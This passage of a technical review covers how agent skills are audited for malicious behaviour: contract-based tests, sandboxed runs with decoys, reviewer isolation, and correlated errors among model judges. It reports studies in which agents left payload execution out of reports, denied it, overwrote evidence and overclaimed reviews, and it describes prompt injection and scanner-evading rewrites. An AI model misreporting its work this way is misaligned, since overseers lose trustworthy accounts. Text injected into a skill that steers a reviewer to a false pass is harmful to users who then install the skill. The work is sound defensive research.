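Red Hat's AgentTrust generates its tests directly from a contract. It tests whole agents that receive work from other agents, not skill packages. Each agent publishes a card that lists what it can do, and other agents rely on the card when they delegate a job. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) gives the example of a weather agent whose card declares one ability, looking up the current weather in cities.

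From this card, AgentTrust generates three kinds of request:

- An in-scope request falls within the declared ability, such as asking for the weather in Paris.
- An out-of-scope request is plainly something else, such as scheduling a meeting for tomorrow afternoon. The weather agent should refuse it.
- A near-miss request shares vocabulary with the declared ability but falls outside it. "How much snow did Boston get last winter?" is about weather, but it calls for historical totals and the agent offers only current conditions.

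According to Red Hat, violations cluster around the near misses.

AgentTrust then uses a model to rate the text of each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance, with a different rubric for each kind of request. It also reads from the trace which tools the agent used. The tools used during in-scope requests form a baseline, and a model checks whether each of them fits an ability on the card. AgentTrust starts from the text score and lowers it if the trace shows a violation.

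| What the trace shows | Score for that request |
|---|---|
| No violation | The text score stands |
| The agent used a declared tool on a request outside its scope | Half the text score |
| The agent answered an in-scope request without its usual tool | Zero |
| The agent used an undeclared tool | Zero, and the agent's overall trust score also becomes zero |

Suppose a user asks the weather agent for hiking trails near Denver, and it replies with trail suggestions and a forecast from its weather tool. If the model rated the text 0.4, the final score would be 0.2. An agent that answers a question about Tokyo's weather with general climate facts, without calling the weather tool, gets zero because the card implies live data. In the worst case, an agent secretly uses an undeclared tool and then politely refuses an out-of-scope request, and its text alone would score well.

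The three kinds of request carry over easily to skills, but the scoring has to change. A weather agent should refuse to schedule a meeting, whereas a general agent with an invoice skill should schedule it without using the skill. The trace also has to include individual commands, files and network addresses, because tool names give too little detail about a skill. An agent may use the same shell tool to rename a file and to upload it. If a file-renaming skill uploaded files on every in-scope request, the baseline would list only "shell", which a model would probably accept as suitable for renaming files.

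AgentTrust also doesn't score tool calls that return an error, on the reasonable grounds that the agent isn't at fault if, for example, a weather service is broken. But in a sandbox that blocks the internet, an attempted upload would also return an error, so a skill reviewer that copied this rule would discard the upload attempt, the most important event in the trace.

AgentTrust covers only single exchanges of one request and one reply, so it can't find harm that develops over a longer conversation. Red Hat adds that the baseline becomes unreliable for agents with dozens of tools, because the in-scope requests may not use all the legitimate ones. Red Hat reports no detection or false positive rate for AgentTrust, so the weather example illustrates the method but doesn't show how well it works.

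### How Runtime Skill Audit tests a skill

Runtime Skill Audit (RSA) tests actual skill packages on OpenClaw. It starts from the ways a particular skill might do harm rather than from a written contract.

RSA first produces a risk profile. A language model reads the skill and a static scanner's findings, then infers which of OpenClaw's tools the skill might use or influence. It groups those tools by what they can affect, such as files, running programs, stored memory, web pages or outgoing messages. The profile also records the skill's apparent purpose, any sensitive data it can reach, and any known attacks it resembles. RSA uses the profile only to choose its tests, not to judge the skill.

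RSA then generates tasks aimed at the risky points in the profile. Each task contains a request that an ordinary user might make, a list of files and folders to create beforehand, and limits on the run, including a time limit and whether the skill gets network access. If the harm might be in a script, the task can also specify the command that runs it. For the file organiser, the request would be to tidy a folder, set up beforehand with an auth.json file containing fake login details.

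The task runs in an isolated OpenClaw agent, with the files, mock credentials and any stored memory already in place. RSA enables only the skill under test, so anything odd in the trace has fewer possible explanations, but RSA also can't find harm that requires two skills together.

Runs often fail for ordinary reasons, such as a missing file or a script without permission to execute. A skill that crashed before doing anything would look harmless, so a separate model diagnoses the failure and chooses from a short list of repairs. It can rewrite the request or the prepared files, make the skill's scripts easier to find, allow more time, switch to a different sandbox image, correct a script's permissions, or turn on network access if the task requires it. RSA then tries again, up to a fixed limit.

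Some skills need an account or an operating system that the sandbox doesn't have. For these, RSA provides simple fake programs that record how the skill tries to use the missing service. One imitates a command for Gmail. With the malicious email skill from Liu and colleagues' study, such a program could record the attacker's address in the blind-copy field without sending the email. But a fake program can give only prepared replies, so a skill that waits for a realistic reply may never reach its harmful step.

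After the run, a model examines the trace, checks whether the task exercised the risk it was aimed at, and gives one of four verdicts, citing specific events as evidence:

- *Benign executed*: the agent finished the task without any security-relevant side effects.
- *Harmful blocked*: the agent recognised something harmful and refused to do it.
- *Harmful executed*: the trace contains harmful actions.
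- *Uncertain*: the trace is incomplete or doesn't support a confident judgement.

RSA labels a skill malicious in both harmful cases, because a refusal protects the user only as long as the user's agent keeps refusing.

RSA uses two sources of prior knowledge to choose tasks and interpret traces. One is a fixed collection of attack patterns, definitions and checklists. The other is a memory of earlier audits, including triggers that worked, false alarms and attacks that RSA missed. The verdict, however, is supposed to rest on the current trace.

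### RSA's results on 100 skills

Lan and Xiao tested RSA on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills and compared it with six static scanners or variants of them. The table leaves out two that together caught only one malicious skill.

| Method | Detection rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 88% | 8% | 90% |
| SkillScanner | 70% | 12% | 77% |
| Aguara | 64% | 14% | 75% |
| Semgrep with custom rules | 34% | 0% | 67% |
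| SkillScanner with a model's judgement | 98% | 90% | 54% |

RSA caught 44 of the 50 malicious skills and wrongly flagged four of the 50 harmless ones. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 76% to 94% for detection and 3% to 19% for false positives. RSA is probably better than SkillScanner, the best static method in the test, but how much better is very uncertain.

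In a registry where 1% of skills were malicious, RSA's rates would produce about nine false alarms for every malicious skill caught.

The 8% false-alarm rate could be too low for skills that send email or make payments, because the test set included no harmless skills of that kind. Lan and Xiao sort the malicious skills by use, and 31 of the 50 fall under networking, payments or email. The harmless skills cover only general assistance, memory, files and running programs. Harmless skills that send email or make payments are the most likely to cause false alarms, because their normal work looks most like an attack. The malicious skills were also a mixture of generated attacks and cases modelled on real ones, so they may differ from what criminals publish.

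To measure the value of prior knowledge, Lan and Xiao ran RSA without it. Detection fell to 82% and false positives rose to 16%. They conclude that the knowledge helps RSA aim its tasks and interpret the traces more consistently. They may well be right, but the difference is three malicious skills and four harmless ones, which could be chance. Part of the knowledge came from running RSA on an initial ten skills, and Lan and Xiao don't say whether those ten were also in the test set. If they were, the full version had an unfair advantage.

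They also don't name the models that RSA used or state how many tasks each skill received. A host that builds its own version with a weaker model or fewer tasks can't assume it will match these rates.

### Skills rewritten to escape static scanners

Lan and Xiao make a stronger claim for RSA against attackers who adapt. They started with 20 malicious skills and, in each round, generated four rewritten versions of each that kept the harmful purpose. They scored the versions with static detectors and used the least suspicious one as the starting point for the next round. SkillScanner and Aguara both caught all 20 originals, but SkillScanner caught none after one round and Aguara caught none after two. RSA caught 19 or 20 in every round.

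The static detectors were almost certain to collapse, since the procedure kept whichever version fooled them best. RSA played no part in the selection, so the attacker never learned what RSA had caught and never tried to evade it. The result shows that RSA doesn't depend on the same surface clues as the two scanners, which is useful because many attackers will test their skills against public scanners before publishing. It doesn't show that RSA can withstand an attacker who adapts to it. To test that, the attacker would have to run RSA on each version and keep the ones it passed.

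The choice of skills may also have helped. All 20 came from three of the seven attack types in the full set: indirect prompt injection, misleading material in code repositories, and malicious installers. The largest type, theft of credentials over the network, didn't appear. Both static detectors caught all 20 originals, compared with 64% and 70% of the full malicious set, so the originals were easier than average to detect.

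### When a runtime verdict comes from reading

Lan and Xiao argue that RSA works because it judges what the agent does instead of how the skill looks. Their own published case complicates this. In it, RSA had the agent look through the documentation of report-brief-sync, a skill that supposedly tidies up reports, and run the skill's script.

The agent read SKILL.md, listed the folder, and opened two scripts. One contained code to send the file containing the agent's login details to a remote server if certain words appeared in the report. The agent recognised this and refused to run either script. The trace contains no network request. RSA returned "harmful blocked", and the skill was malicious.

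Calling this skill malicious is sensible, since nobody would want to install it. But the evidence came from a model reading source code, as in a static review, and the theft was never attempted in the sandbox. Lan and Xiao don't report how many of the 44 detections were of this kind, so it's unclear from their test how much of RSA's advantage comes from running skills and how much from having a capable model read them during a realistic task.

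In this case, the agent's reading had some advantages over an ordinary scan because the task led the agent to the relevant script and gave it a concrete purpose to compare the code with. If the agent had run the script without reading it, as agents often do, the monitoring might still have caught the upload, provided the report contained one of the trigger words. A review that runs skills can catch a problem through either reading or monitoring. It should record which one produced the verdict, because an agent that reads the code can also refuse to run a harmless script by mistake.

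### Decoys and control runs

SkillSentry combines the contract and the risk profile. It first infers what the advertised task requires, and a skill can't widen that contract by asking for more permissions. It then writes a test plan for each suspicious part of the files, with a possible trigger, the expected action, why that action would exceed the contract, and what evidence would show that it had happened. A model discards plans that the files don't support.

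Each remaining plan leads to four runs. Two take place in an ordinary environment, one with the skill and one without. The other two add a decoy, such as a fake password file, chosen to give the behavior being tested an opportunity to occur. Everything else stays the same. If a behavior also occurs without the skill, it probably comes from the agent or the task. Behavior that occurs only with both the skill and the decoy suggests that the skill led the agent to act on the decoy.

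One of Li and colleagues' cases shows how this can test a claim in the documentation. According to the documentation of a skill for daily health briefings, its cleanup script would delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. A model that read the skill accepted the claim as true. SkillSentry put dummy files in the cleanup folder and ran the task without giving confirmation. The files disappeared when the skill was enabled and remained when it was not, and a repeat produced the same result.

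Removing the decoys lowered SkillSentry's average F1 score from 96.3% to 85.5%. Removing the control runs, in which the agent works without the skill, raised the average false positive rate from 3.2% to 10%. Both comparisons appear to use the same small samples as the test with unguided tasks, so the rise in false positives may come from a handful of harmless skills. Independent work by Pandey and colleagues also supports using control runs. They ran controls for a small group of listings, and every control run included shell commands and reads of the environment settings. Without the controls, a reviewer could easily have blamed the skills for the agent's normal activity.

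The extra runs take more time and computation. On a sample of 200 skills, SkillSentry took about two minutes per skill and nearly 190,000 tokens of model input, while the static scanners took between two and 51 seconds. That seems acceptable for a skill somebody is about to install. People running a registry with tens of thousands of listings would probably want a faster first pass that uses fewer tokens.

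### Failed runs and the choice of execution agent

A short time limit can make malicious skills look nearly harmless to a reviewer who checks only the command log. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents completed 5,629 runs with malicious skill files, and the command log confirmed that the harmful code had executed in only one. The paper attributes this to its own set-up, which limited each run to 120 seconds in a fairly restrictive sandbox. An agent would typically announce that it was about to run the command and then run out of time. For one combination of agent and skill files, judges who also counted declared intentions rated 362 of 471 runs as successful attacks.

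Zhao and colleagues handle failed tests more carefully. They tie each run to a specific suspicion from the static review and call the result inconclusive if the agent refused, didn't load the skill, never reached the suspicious code, or ran out of time, or if the monitoring was incomplete. SkillSentry similarly marks a test "unresolved" if the run doesn't reach the behavior in question. Zhao and colleagues also give every run its own decoy secrets, so a leaked secret can be traced to one skill and one run.

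SkillAudit has a gap at an earlier stage. It creates one safety test for each problem its static scan finds, so it creates none when the scan finds nothing. Of the 226 popular skills it assessed, 128 had no findings and received a perfect safety score without any run aimed at finding harm. The scanner caught 97% of the serious problems that experts planted in a separate set of skills, but planted problems may be easier to find than those a real attacker hides. A few tests based on the contract would give the review a second chance to find problems the scan missed.

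The same tests can also give different results depending on the execution agent. *SkillAudit* ran its safety tests with three combinations of agent software and model. It confirmed the suspected risk in 23% of tests with Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 37% with Codex and GPT-5.1, and 53% with Codex and GPT-5.4. For the most serious findings, the rates ranged from 18% to 46%. Sonnet 4.6 refused more often than the others, while GPT-5.1 more often started risky actions without completing them. Newer models have since replaced all three, but a skill can still look much safer when the agent testing it is more likely to refuse risky instructions.

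It makes sense to run the tests with the user's own agent, since that gives the best indication of what would happen on the user's machine. But if that agent refuses everything suspicious, the tests reveal little about what the skill would do if the agent did not refuse. For a skill that will have access to anything valuable, the host could repeat the tests with a more compliant agent, which is more likely to carry out any harmful step where the monitoring can record it.

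## Isolating the reviewer and choosing its model

After a test run, the reviewer model has to read a trace that contains a lot of text written by the skill's author. The agent's messages quote SKILL.md, the scripts print whatever the author wanted, and even a file name can contain a message. Isolation is supposed to make reading the trace safe, but calling a reviewer "isolated" can mean any of four things.

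| Form of isolation | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The skill runs in a sandbox | The skill damages real files or steals real passwords during the test | The reviewer approves the skill, which then runs outside the sandbox |
| The reviewer has no tools, credentials or network access | Hostile text makes the reviewer run a command or send data out | Hostile text changes the verdict |
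| The reviewer shares no conversation or memory with the execution agent | The reviewer goes easy on actions that look like its own | The model makes the mistakes it would make in any conversation |
| The reviewer is a different model | The reviewer repeats mistakes peculiar to the execution agent's model | Both models make the same mistake |

A system can have one of these without the others. For example, an operator might run the skill in a secure sandbox, then give the trace to a reviewer with shell access to the operator's own computer. Hostile text in the trace could then lead the reviewer to damage the machine that the sandbox was meant to protect. The sandbox must also be secure, and Lan and Xiao assume that RSA's own infrastructure is trustworthy.

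The reviewer loses little by having no tools, because judging a trace only requires reading. A program can collect the evidence and place it in the reviewer's prompt. If an AI company hosts the model, the prompt has to be sent over the internet, but the model itself doesn't need to be able to open a connection. A model on local hardware can run with the network disconnected.

### Why the reviewer needs a fresh conversation

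It would be cheapest to ask the execution agent itself, at the end of the run, whether it had done anything wrong. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of self-review with ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias*. In one experiment, they planted comments in code repositories that led a model to write insecure code, much as a malicious skill might. When this worked, they asked the model whether to approve the code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the code when asked in the conversation where it wrote it as when shown the same code in a new conversation.

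They also tested ordinary coding tasks, where software tests could show whether each patch worked. They measured the ratings with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.99 when they rated a patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when they rated one from their previous turn, and 0.89 when they wrote and rated it in the same response.

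Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference. The bias came mainly from the patch appearing in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Allowing one model to reason at greater length didn't consistently reduce it. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after it had disclosed them itself.

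A host could easily overlook this problem when testing a reviewer on stored examples, because self-review formats also scored 0.99 on patches that another model had written. The experiments used short tasks and models that have since been replaced, so the size of the effect in current agents is uncertain. But opening a new conversation takes so little effort that a host needn't wait for better evidence. The reviewer should also start without the agent's stored memory, since the skill may have written to it during the run.

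### How a harmless reviewer can still approve a harmful skill

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that hostile text will sometimes mislead a model. They argue that once a model has read untrusted text, the surrounding system should make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. One of their designs, which they credit to Simon Willison, uses a privileged model that has tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. Software restricts what the quarantined model can pass back.

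In a skill review, the reviewer would be the quarantined model. The program that enables skills would be able to act but would receive only a verdict from a short list, such as "pass", "fail" or "uncertain". No text in the trace could then reach that program as an instruction.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that this still leaves some attacks possible. In one of their examples, an agent collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model call reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file wrongly counted as an invoice, but could have achieved the same thing by sending a real one. In a similar design for screening job applicants, an applicant can still inflate their own résumé's score but can't damage anybody else's. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*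 (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that text written to influence the model can raise an applicant's ranking without adding any qualifications, most reliably when the candidates are similar and few of them try it.

The remaining weakness is much more serious in a skill review, where a false "pass" is all the attacker wants, than in invoice filing, where an attacker gains little from getting a false invoice into a folder. Removing the reviewer's tools protects the reviewer's machine, but the user then installs the skill on their own, so the verdict needs separate protections.

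### Limiting the author's influence on the verdict

One protection is to give the reviewer structured records instead of free text. A script might print that it is "syncing your backup", while the monitoring software records that it read auth.json and contacted an unapproved address. The reviewer can judge most clauses of a contract from the monitor's record alone. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar approach for coding assistants, in which a quarantined model converts documentation into a strictly formatted description where, for example, method names are limited to 30 characters. Hostile instructions are unlikely to remain after that conversion. But the reviewer has to read prose to check some clauses, such as the invoice contract's rule that the agent's closing message must be accurate.

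The system can also use a separate model call to read each file, so that a reassuring sentence in SKILL.md can't affect how a model interprets a script. This can't be the whole review, because the PowerPoint skill looked harmful only when a reader considered its instructions and script together. A sensible compromise is to extract facts from each file separately and then judge the combined facts.

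Another protection is to require a quotation for every claim. BIV discards claims that lack one, and *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires its reviewing agents to cite the code or documentation behind each vulnerability. This helps against invented problems, but an attacker usually wants the reviewer to overlook a problem, and a reviewer that reports no finding has nothing to quote. Requiring the reviewer to give an answer for every clause of the contract, with the relevant events from the trace, would at least make an omission visible.

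A fixed output format helps stop the reviewer from passing instructions to whatever reads the verdict, but it must exclude free text to stop this completely. Many reviewers also write an explanation, which may repeat the attacker's words. The program that enables skills should therefore ignore the explanation, and nobody should pass it to another agent that has tools.

Finally, fixed rules can work alongside the model. In SkillProbe's first stage, several checks examine a skill, and any one of them can block it. An attacker who persuades the model still has to get past the other checks, although fixed rules only help with behavior that someone anticipated.

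Even a system with several of these protections can leave the reviewer exposed. SKILLLITE (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a system for reviewing skills with small models, gives its judge a structured report with a source for each finding. But the judge's prompt also contains all of SKILL.md, and the system uses the same file to infer the skill's purpose, which can excuse suspicious behavior. The study excludes attacks on the underlying model, so its results don't show how well the judge would resist text addressed to it.

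### Whether a different model makes different mistakes

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 10% of malicious skills, and the host rejects a skill if either of them flags it. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a skill in 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 1%. If they always miss the same skills, the second reviewer adds nothing and the host still misses 10%. In general, the share that both miss is

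*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share that each reviewer misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses.

Measurements from other judging tasks suggest that *ρ* can be high. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with trusted answers. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

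Using a second model from another company didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one (a model that anybody can download and run), but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested larger panels. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

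*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

which comes to 2.2 for these nine, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel.

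Applying these correlations to the two skill reviewers gives a sense of how much they matter.

| Correlation between misses | Malicious skills that both miss | Where the correlation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | Independent reviewers |
| 0.07 | 1.6% | A leading model and a small open-weight one (Hossain and colleagues) |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | The average pair in a panel of nine (Kohli) |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | Three leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) |
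| 1 | 10.0% | Reviewers that always miss the same skills |

A second reviewer is still useful at a correlation of 0.56, since it reduces misses from 10% to 6%. But expecting 1% would be badly overconfident.

The earlier paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across many more models, over 350 in total. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a different brand name is weak evidence of a different model. The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to skill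 reviews, because two reviewers choosing between "safe" and "malicious" always agree when both are wrong. The relevant measure for skill reviews is how often both reviewers are wrong about the same skill.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that fits this case better. It is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

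where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Two reviewers that are each right about 90% of skills would agree on 82% of them by chance, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agreed on 92%, their similarity would be 0.56. The full measure also takes account of how confident each model is. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of models from different developers became more alike as the models became more capable.

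They also found that model judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. If this also holds for skill reviews, a reviewer similar to the execution agent might too readily accept the agent's account of what it did. That is another reason to rely on the system's records.

### Evidence from security work

The evidence from security studies is more mixed. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), models searched computer logs for signs of an attack. They produced 37 different false alarms on the raw logs, and only one came from more than one model. This suggests that comparing several models could remove many false alarms. But a log contains many innocent entries that a model could wrongly flag, so two models can easily choose different ones. If two models both misjudge a harmless skill,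 they make the same error of calling it harmful, and comparing their verdicts won't reveal it.

Sometimes the false alarms do coincide. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) had models look for flaws in JavaScript projects. One project contained a mock helper that resembled a database query, and all 25 model runs on it reported a database vulnerability. Missed problems can coincide too. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a set of code samples that every model tested, including specialised security models, consistently failed on. None of these studies measured how often two reviewers miss the same malicious skill, which is the figure a host needs.

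Different models could miss the same malicious skill more often than the correlations above suggest, because an attacker can test a skill against several popular models and publish a version that all of them pass. The judges in the correlation studies mostly evaluated material that wasn't designed to fool them.

How the host combines the verdicts also matters. *SkillSieve* (2026) sends its most doubtful skills to a jury of three models from different developers. A simple majority vote would have passed a malicious skill among the 83 sent to the jury. If the host instead rejects a skill when any reviewer objects, one reviewer's correct objection can't be outvoted, but false alarms increase. Two reviewers that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless skills would together flag almost 10% if their errors were independent.

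A host can measure how often two reviewers miss the same skills by running both on 100 known malicious skills. If each misses ten and their errors are independent, they should share about one miss, so six shared misses would be a clear warning. Adding a check that isn't a language model may help more than adding a third model. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* found that models and a fixed-rule scanner missed different things, with the models weaker on systematic problems such as missing resource limits. Snyk sells the scanner and used the scanner's findings as the answer key, so the comparison can't establish which is better overall, but the difference in what they miss is plausible. In a skill review, a program that checks the network log plays a role similar to the scanner's.

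### What small models can do as reviewers

Running a small model on the host's own hardware has the advantage of keeping the skill's files on the host's machines, but small models are very poor reviewers without help. Ou and colleagues tested four, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, on the real malicious skills from Liu and colleagues' study and 299 harmless skills. The models received each skill's files and had to classify the skill as malicious or harmless. The best of the five set-ups caught 9.6% of the malicious skills, and the worst caught none. Combining their votes would not have solved the problem, because all five together would have caught less than a quarter of the malicious skills even if no two had caught the same one.

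SKILLLITE leaves the model less to do:

1. Fixed programs search every file for sensitive operations, hidden content and attempts to get around the user's approval.
2. The model reads SKILL.md, states the skill's purpose, and lists the capabilities that the purpose requires.
3. Software attaches the surrounding source text to each finding and assembles a report.
4. The model decides whether the skill's purpose justifies what the report contains.

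The same models did far better with this help.

| Model | Detection rate alone | Detection rate with SKILLLITE | False positive rate alone | False positive rate with SKILLLITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 E4B | 3.8% | 73.7% | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.8% | 61.2% | 0% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, with reasoning | 5.7% | 63.7% | 0% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, without reasoning | 9.6% | 82.2% | 2.0% | 24.4% |
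| Mixtral | 0% | 53.5% | 0% | 10.4% |

With Gemma4 E4B, a SKILLLITE review took about 19 seconds instead of nine. It still missed a quarter of the malicious skills, which is a lot for a host that has no other check. Tencent's scanner, using the same small model, caught 87.3% but wrongly flagged 16.7% of the harmless skills and took 94 seconds. In a registry where 1% of skills were malicious, SKILLLITE would raise about six false alarms for every malicious skill caught, and Tencent's scanner about 19. A registry would probably prefer SKILLLITE, while someone checking a single skill might accept more false alarms for the higher detection rate.

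The unaided models' results also depended heavily on the test set. On its own, Gemma4 E4B caught 47.4% of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*, a larger collection that includes many generated attacks, but only 3.8% of the real malicious skills in the smaller set. A host that relied on the larger benchmark would have greatly overestimated how well this reviewer catches real attacks.

Ou and colleagues removed parts of SKILLLITE and tested it on a third collection of skills. The full system caught 96.1% of the malicious ones. It caught 32.6% without the programs that search for evidence and 29.2% without the step that works out the skill's purpose. Both figures are well below the 64.0% that Gemma4 E4B caught on its own. The judge's instructions probably explain this. They include the rule that a sensitive capability doesn't prove malice, and a judge without the information to apply it may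 clear almost everything. A host that copied the instructions without the evidence gathering could end up with a worse reviewer than the model alone.

SKILLLITE is also less accurate on skills that contain no code. On the real malicious skills and their harmless counterparts, its F1 score was 0.925 for packages written in a single programming language and 0.455 for packages without detected code. The other scanners tested did even worse on packages without code, which is worrying because Liu and colleagues found most flaws in SKILL.md. SKILLLITE only reads files, so its results don't show whether a small model could judge the trace of a test run.

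A host doesn't have to use a small model just to keep costs down. *SkillSieve* estimates that model fees average $0.006 per skill, because a fast local program examines every skill first and sends only the suspicious ones to a language model. Larger models also benefit from organised evidence, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when given BIV's findings.

### Dividing the review among several agents

SkillProbe divides a review among groups of agents. The first group looks for known malicious patterns. The second compares a skill's declared capabilities with its actual ones, much as BIV does, using separate agents for the documentation and the code. The last group looks for dangerous combinations of skills, which a review of each skill alone could miss. For example, one skill might pass on text from the internet while another runs text as commands.

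This arrangement plausibly improves security, because the agent that reads the code doesn't need to see the author's description of it. But in SkillProbe's main scan of 2,500 popular ClawHub skills, the agents all used the same model, Nex-N1, so any weakness in that model could affect every stage.

Guo and colleagues also ran the whole system with each of eight models on the 20 most downloaded skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked nine of them "conditional", meaning they had minor problems or needed human review, while GPT-5.2-Codex marked only one. One skill was marked conditional by all eight models. The average review took between 18.5 and 282 seconds, depending on the model.

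Nobody had established the right verdicts for these 20 skills, so Sonnet may have been more thorough than the other models or only stricter. Guo and colleagues also didn't compare the divided review with a review by a single agent. The experiment does show that changing only the model can change the verdict on nearly half of the skills. A host should therefore record which model and version produced each verdict, and test the reviewer with any new model on known skills before switching to it.

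## Turning recorded behaviour into a verdict

Any model that reviews a test run has to decide how far to trust each part of the trace. Monitoring software produces some of it, and the rest is text that the execution agent wrote about itself.

### What a test run leaves behind

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates an agent's plan and final report, which the agent writes, from the log of tool calls it executed. A skill review also needs records from outside the agent, because a tool call may show only that the agent ran a script called rename.py, and that script could have done anything the sandbox allowed.

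*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) ran 3,156 skills in containers that recorded network traffic, file activity, printed output and system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. The study also supplied fake credentials and checked for them in network traffic, unexpected files and the agent's output.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
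|---|---|---|
| The agent's messages | What the agent told the user | Anything the agent left out or got wrong |
| Tool calls | Which tools and commands the agent used | What a script did after it started |
| System calls | Which files, programs and connections each process opened | Whether the task required them |
| File snapshots before and after | Lasting changes | Files that a program only read, or created and then deleted |
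| Network records | Which addresses a program contacted or tried to contact | The content of encrypted requests |

The sandbox and the agent produce plenty of activity of their own, so Zhao and colleagues separate the skill's events from those of the set-up and the agent software before drawing conclusions.

### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, compared agents' reports with file records from a monitor outside the agents' environment. They gave 15 models a routine data task in a folder containing an untrusted Python file, which Python could load in place of a standard library. Loading the file ran a harmless payload that left a marker on disk.

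The payload ran in 62 of 90 trials. In 49 of those 62, the agent didn't mention the problem in its final report. In three reports, the agent denied that the file had run, although the monitor had logged 19 executions in one of those trials. Agents had expressed some awareness of the risk in 46 of the 62 trials, so ignorance doesn't explain all the omissions.

Inspecting the folder afterwards could also mislead a reviewer. Agents deleted or overwrote the marker in 10 of the 62 trials. In another, the payload never ran, but the agent saved its own report where the marker would have been. Each model had only six trials, so the study is weak evidence about any particular model, but it leaves little doubt that reports and final files can both be misleading.

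Agents also misreport ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate group of claims that agents retracted or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated the agent's success.

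In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent read none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. In 80% of those runs, it claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. A reviewer that searches a long trace with tools might also skip parts of it without saying so, which is another reason for a program to put the evidence directly into the reviewer's prompt.

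An agent's report of a refusal needs similar care. If an agent says it refused to send out a password, *The Devil Wears Markdown* doesn't treat this as evidence that anything was sent, but does check where the request came from. If the instruction is in SKILL.md, the refusal has helped uncover a dangerous skill, even though the network log is empty.

The agent's messages are still good evidence of what the agent told the user. Some malicious instructions affect only those messages and leave no trace in the system calls, so *MalSkillBench*'s verifier has a model judge the messages. The invoice contract's clause about an accurate closing message also requires the reviewer to read what the agent wrote.

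### Scoring the evidence before a model decides

*The Devil Wears Markdown* combines three layers of analysis. The static layer searches the skill's files with 58,674 rules and grades each match as low, medium or high severity. Most of these rules come from general malware detection, so a match counts only as supporting evidence.

In the dynamic layer, Claude Opus 4.8 works with the skill in a sandbox for up to 300 seconds. It is told to try only safe, local actions, and to skip anything dangerous and record why. Software then looks for suspicious patterns in the agent's output, system calls, network traffic and file changes. It gives each pattern 40, 70 or 100 points depending on severity, then adjusts the score for the strength of the evidence.

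| Evidence for the pattern | Multiplier | Limit on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Security-related talk with no source in the skill | 0.45 | At most 25 |
| A weak supporting sign of intent, with no matching action | 0.50 | At most 25 |
| Intent without an action or much support | 0.55 | At most 30 |
| Intent that matches a specific command, path or piece of code | 0.70 | None |
| A dangerous instruction in the skill that the agent safely skipped | 0.85 | At least 85 |
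| An action that the records show | 1.00 | None |
| An action that several independent records show | 1.15 | None |

No pattern can exceed 100 points. The dynamic score is

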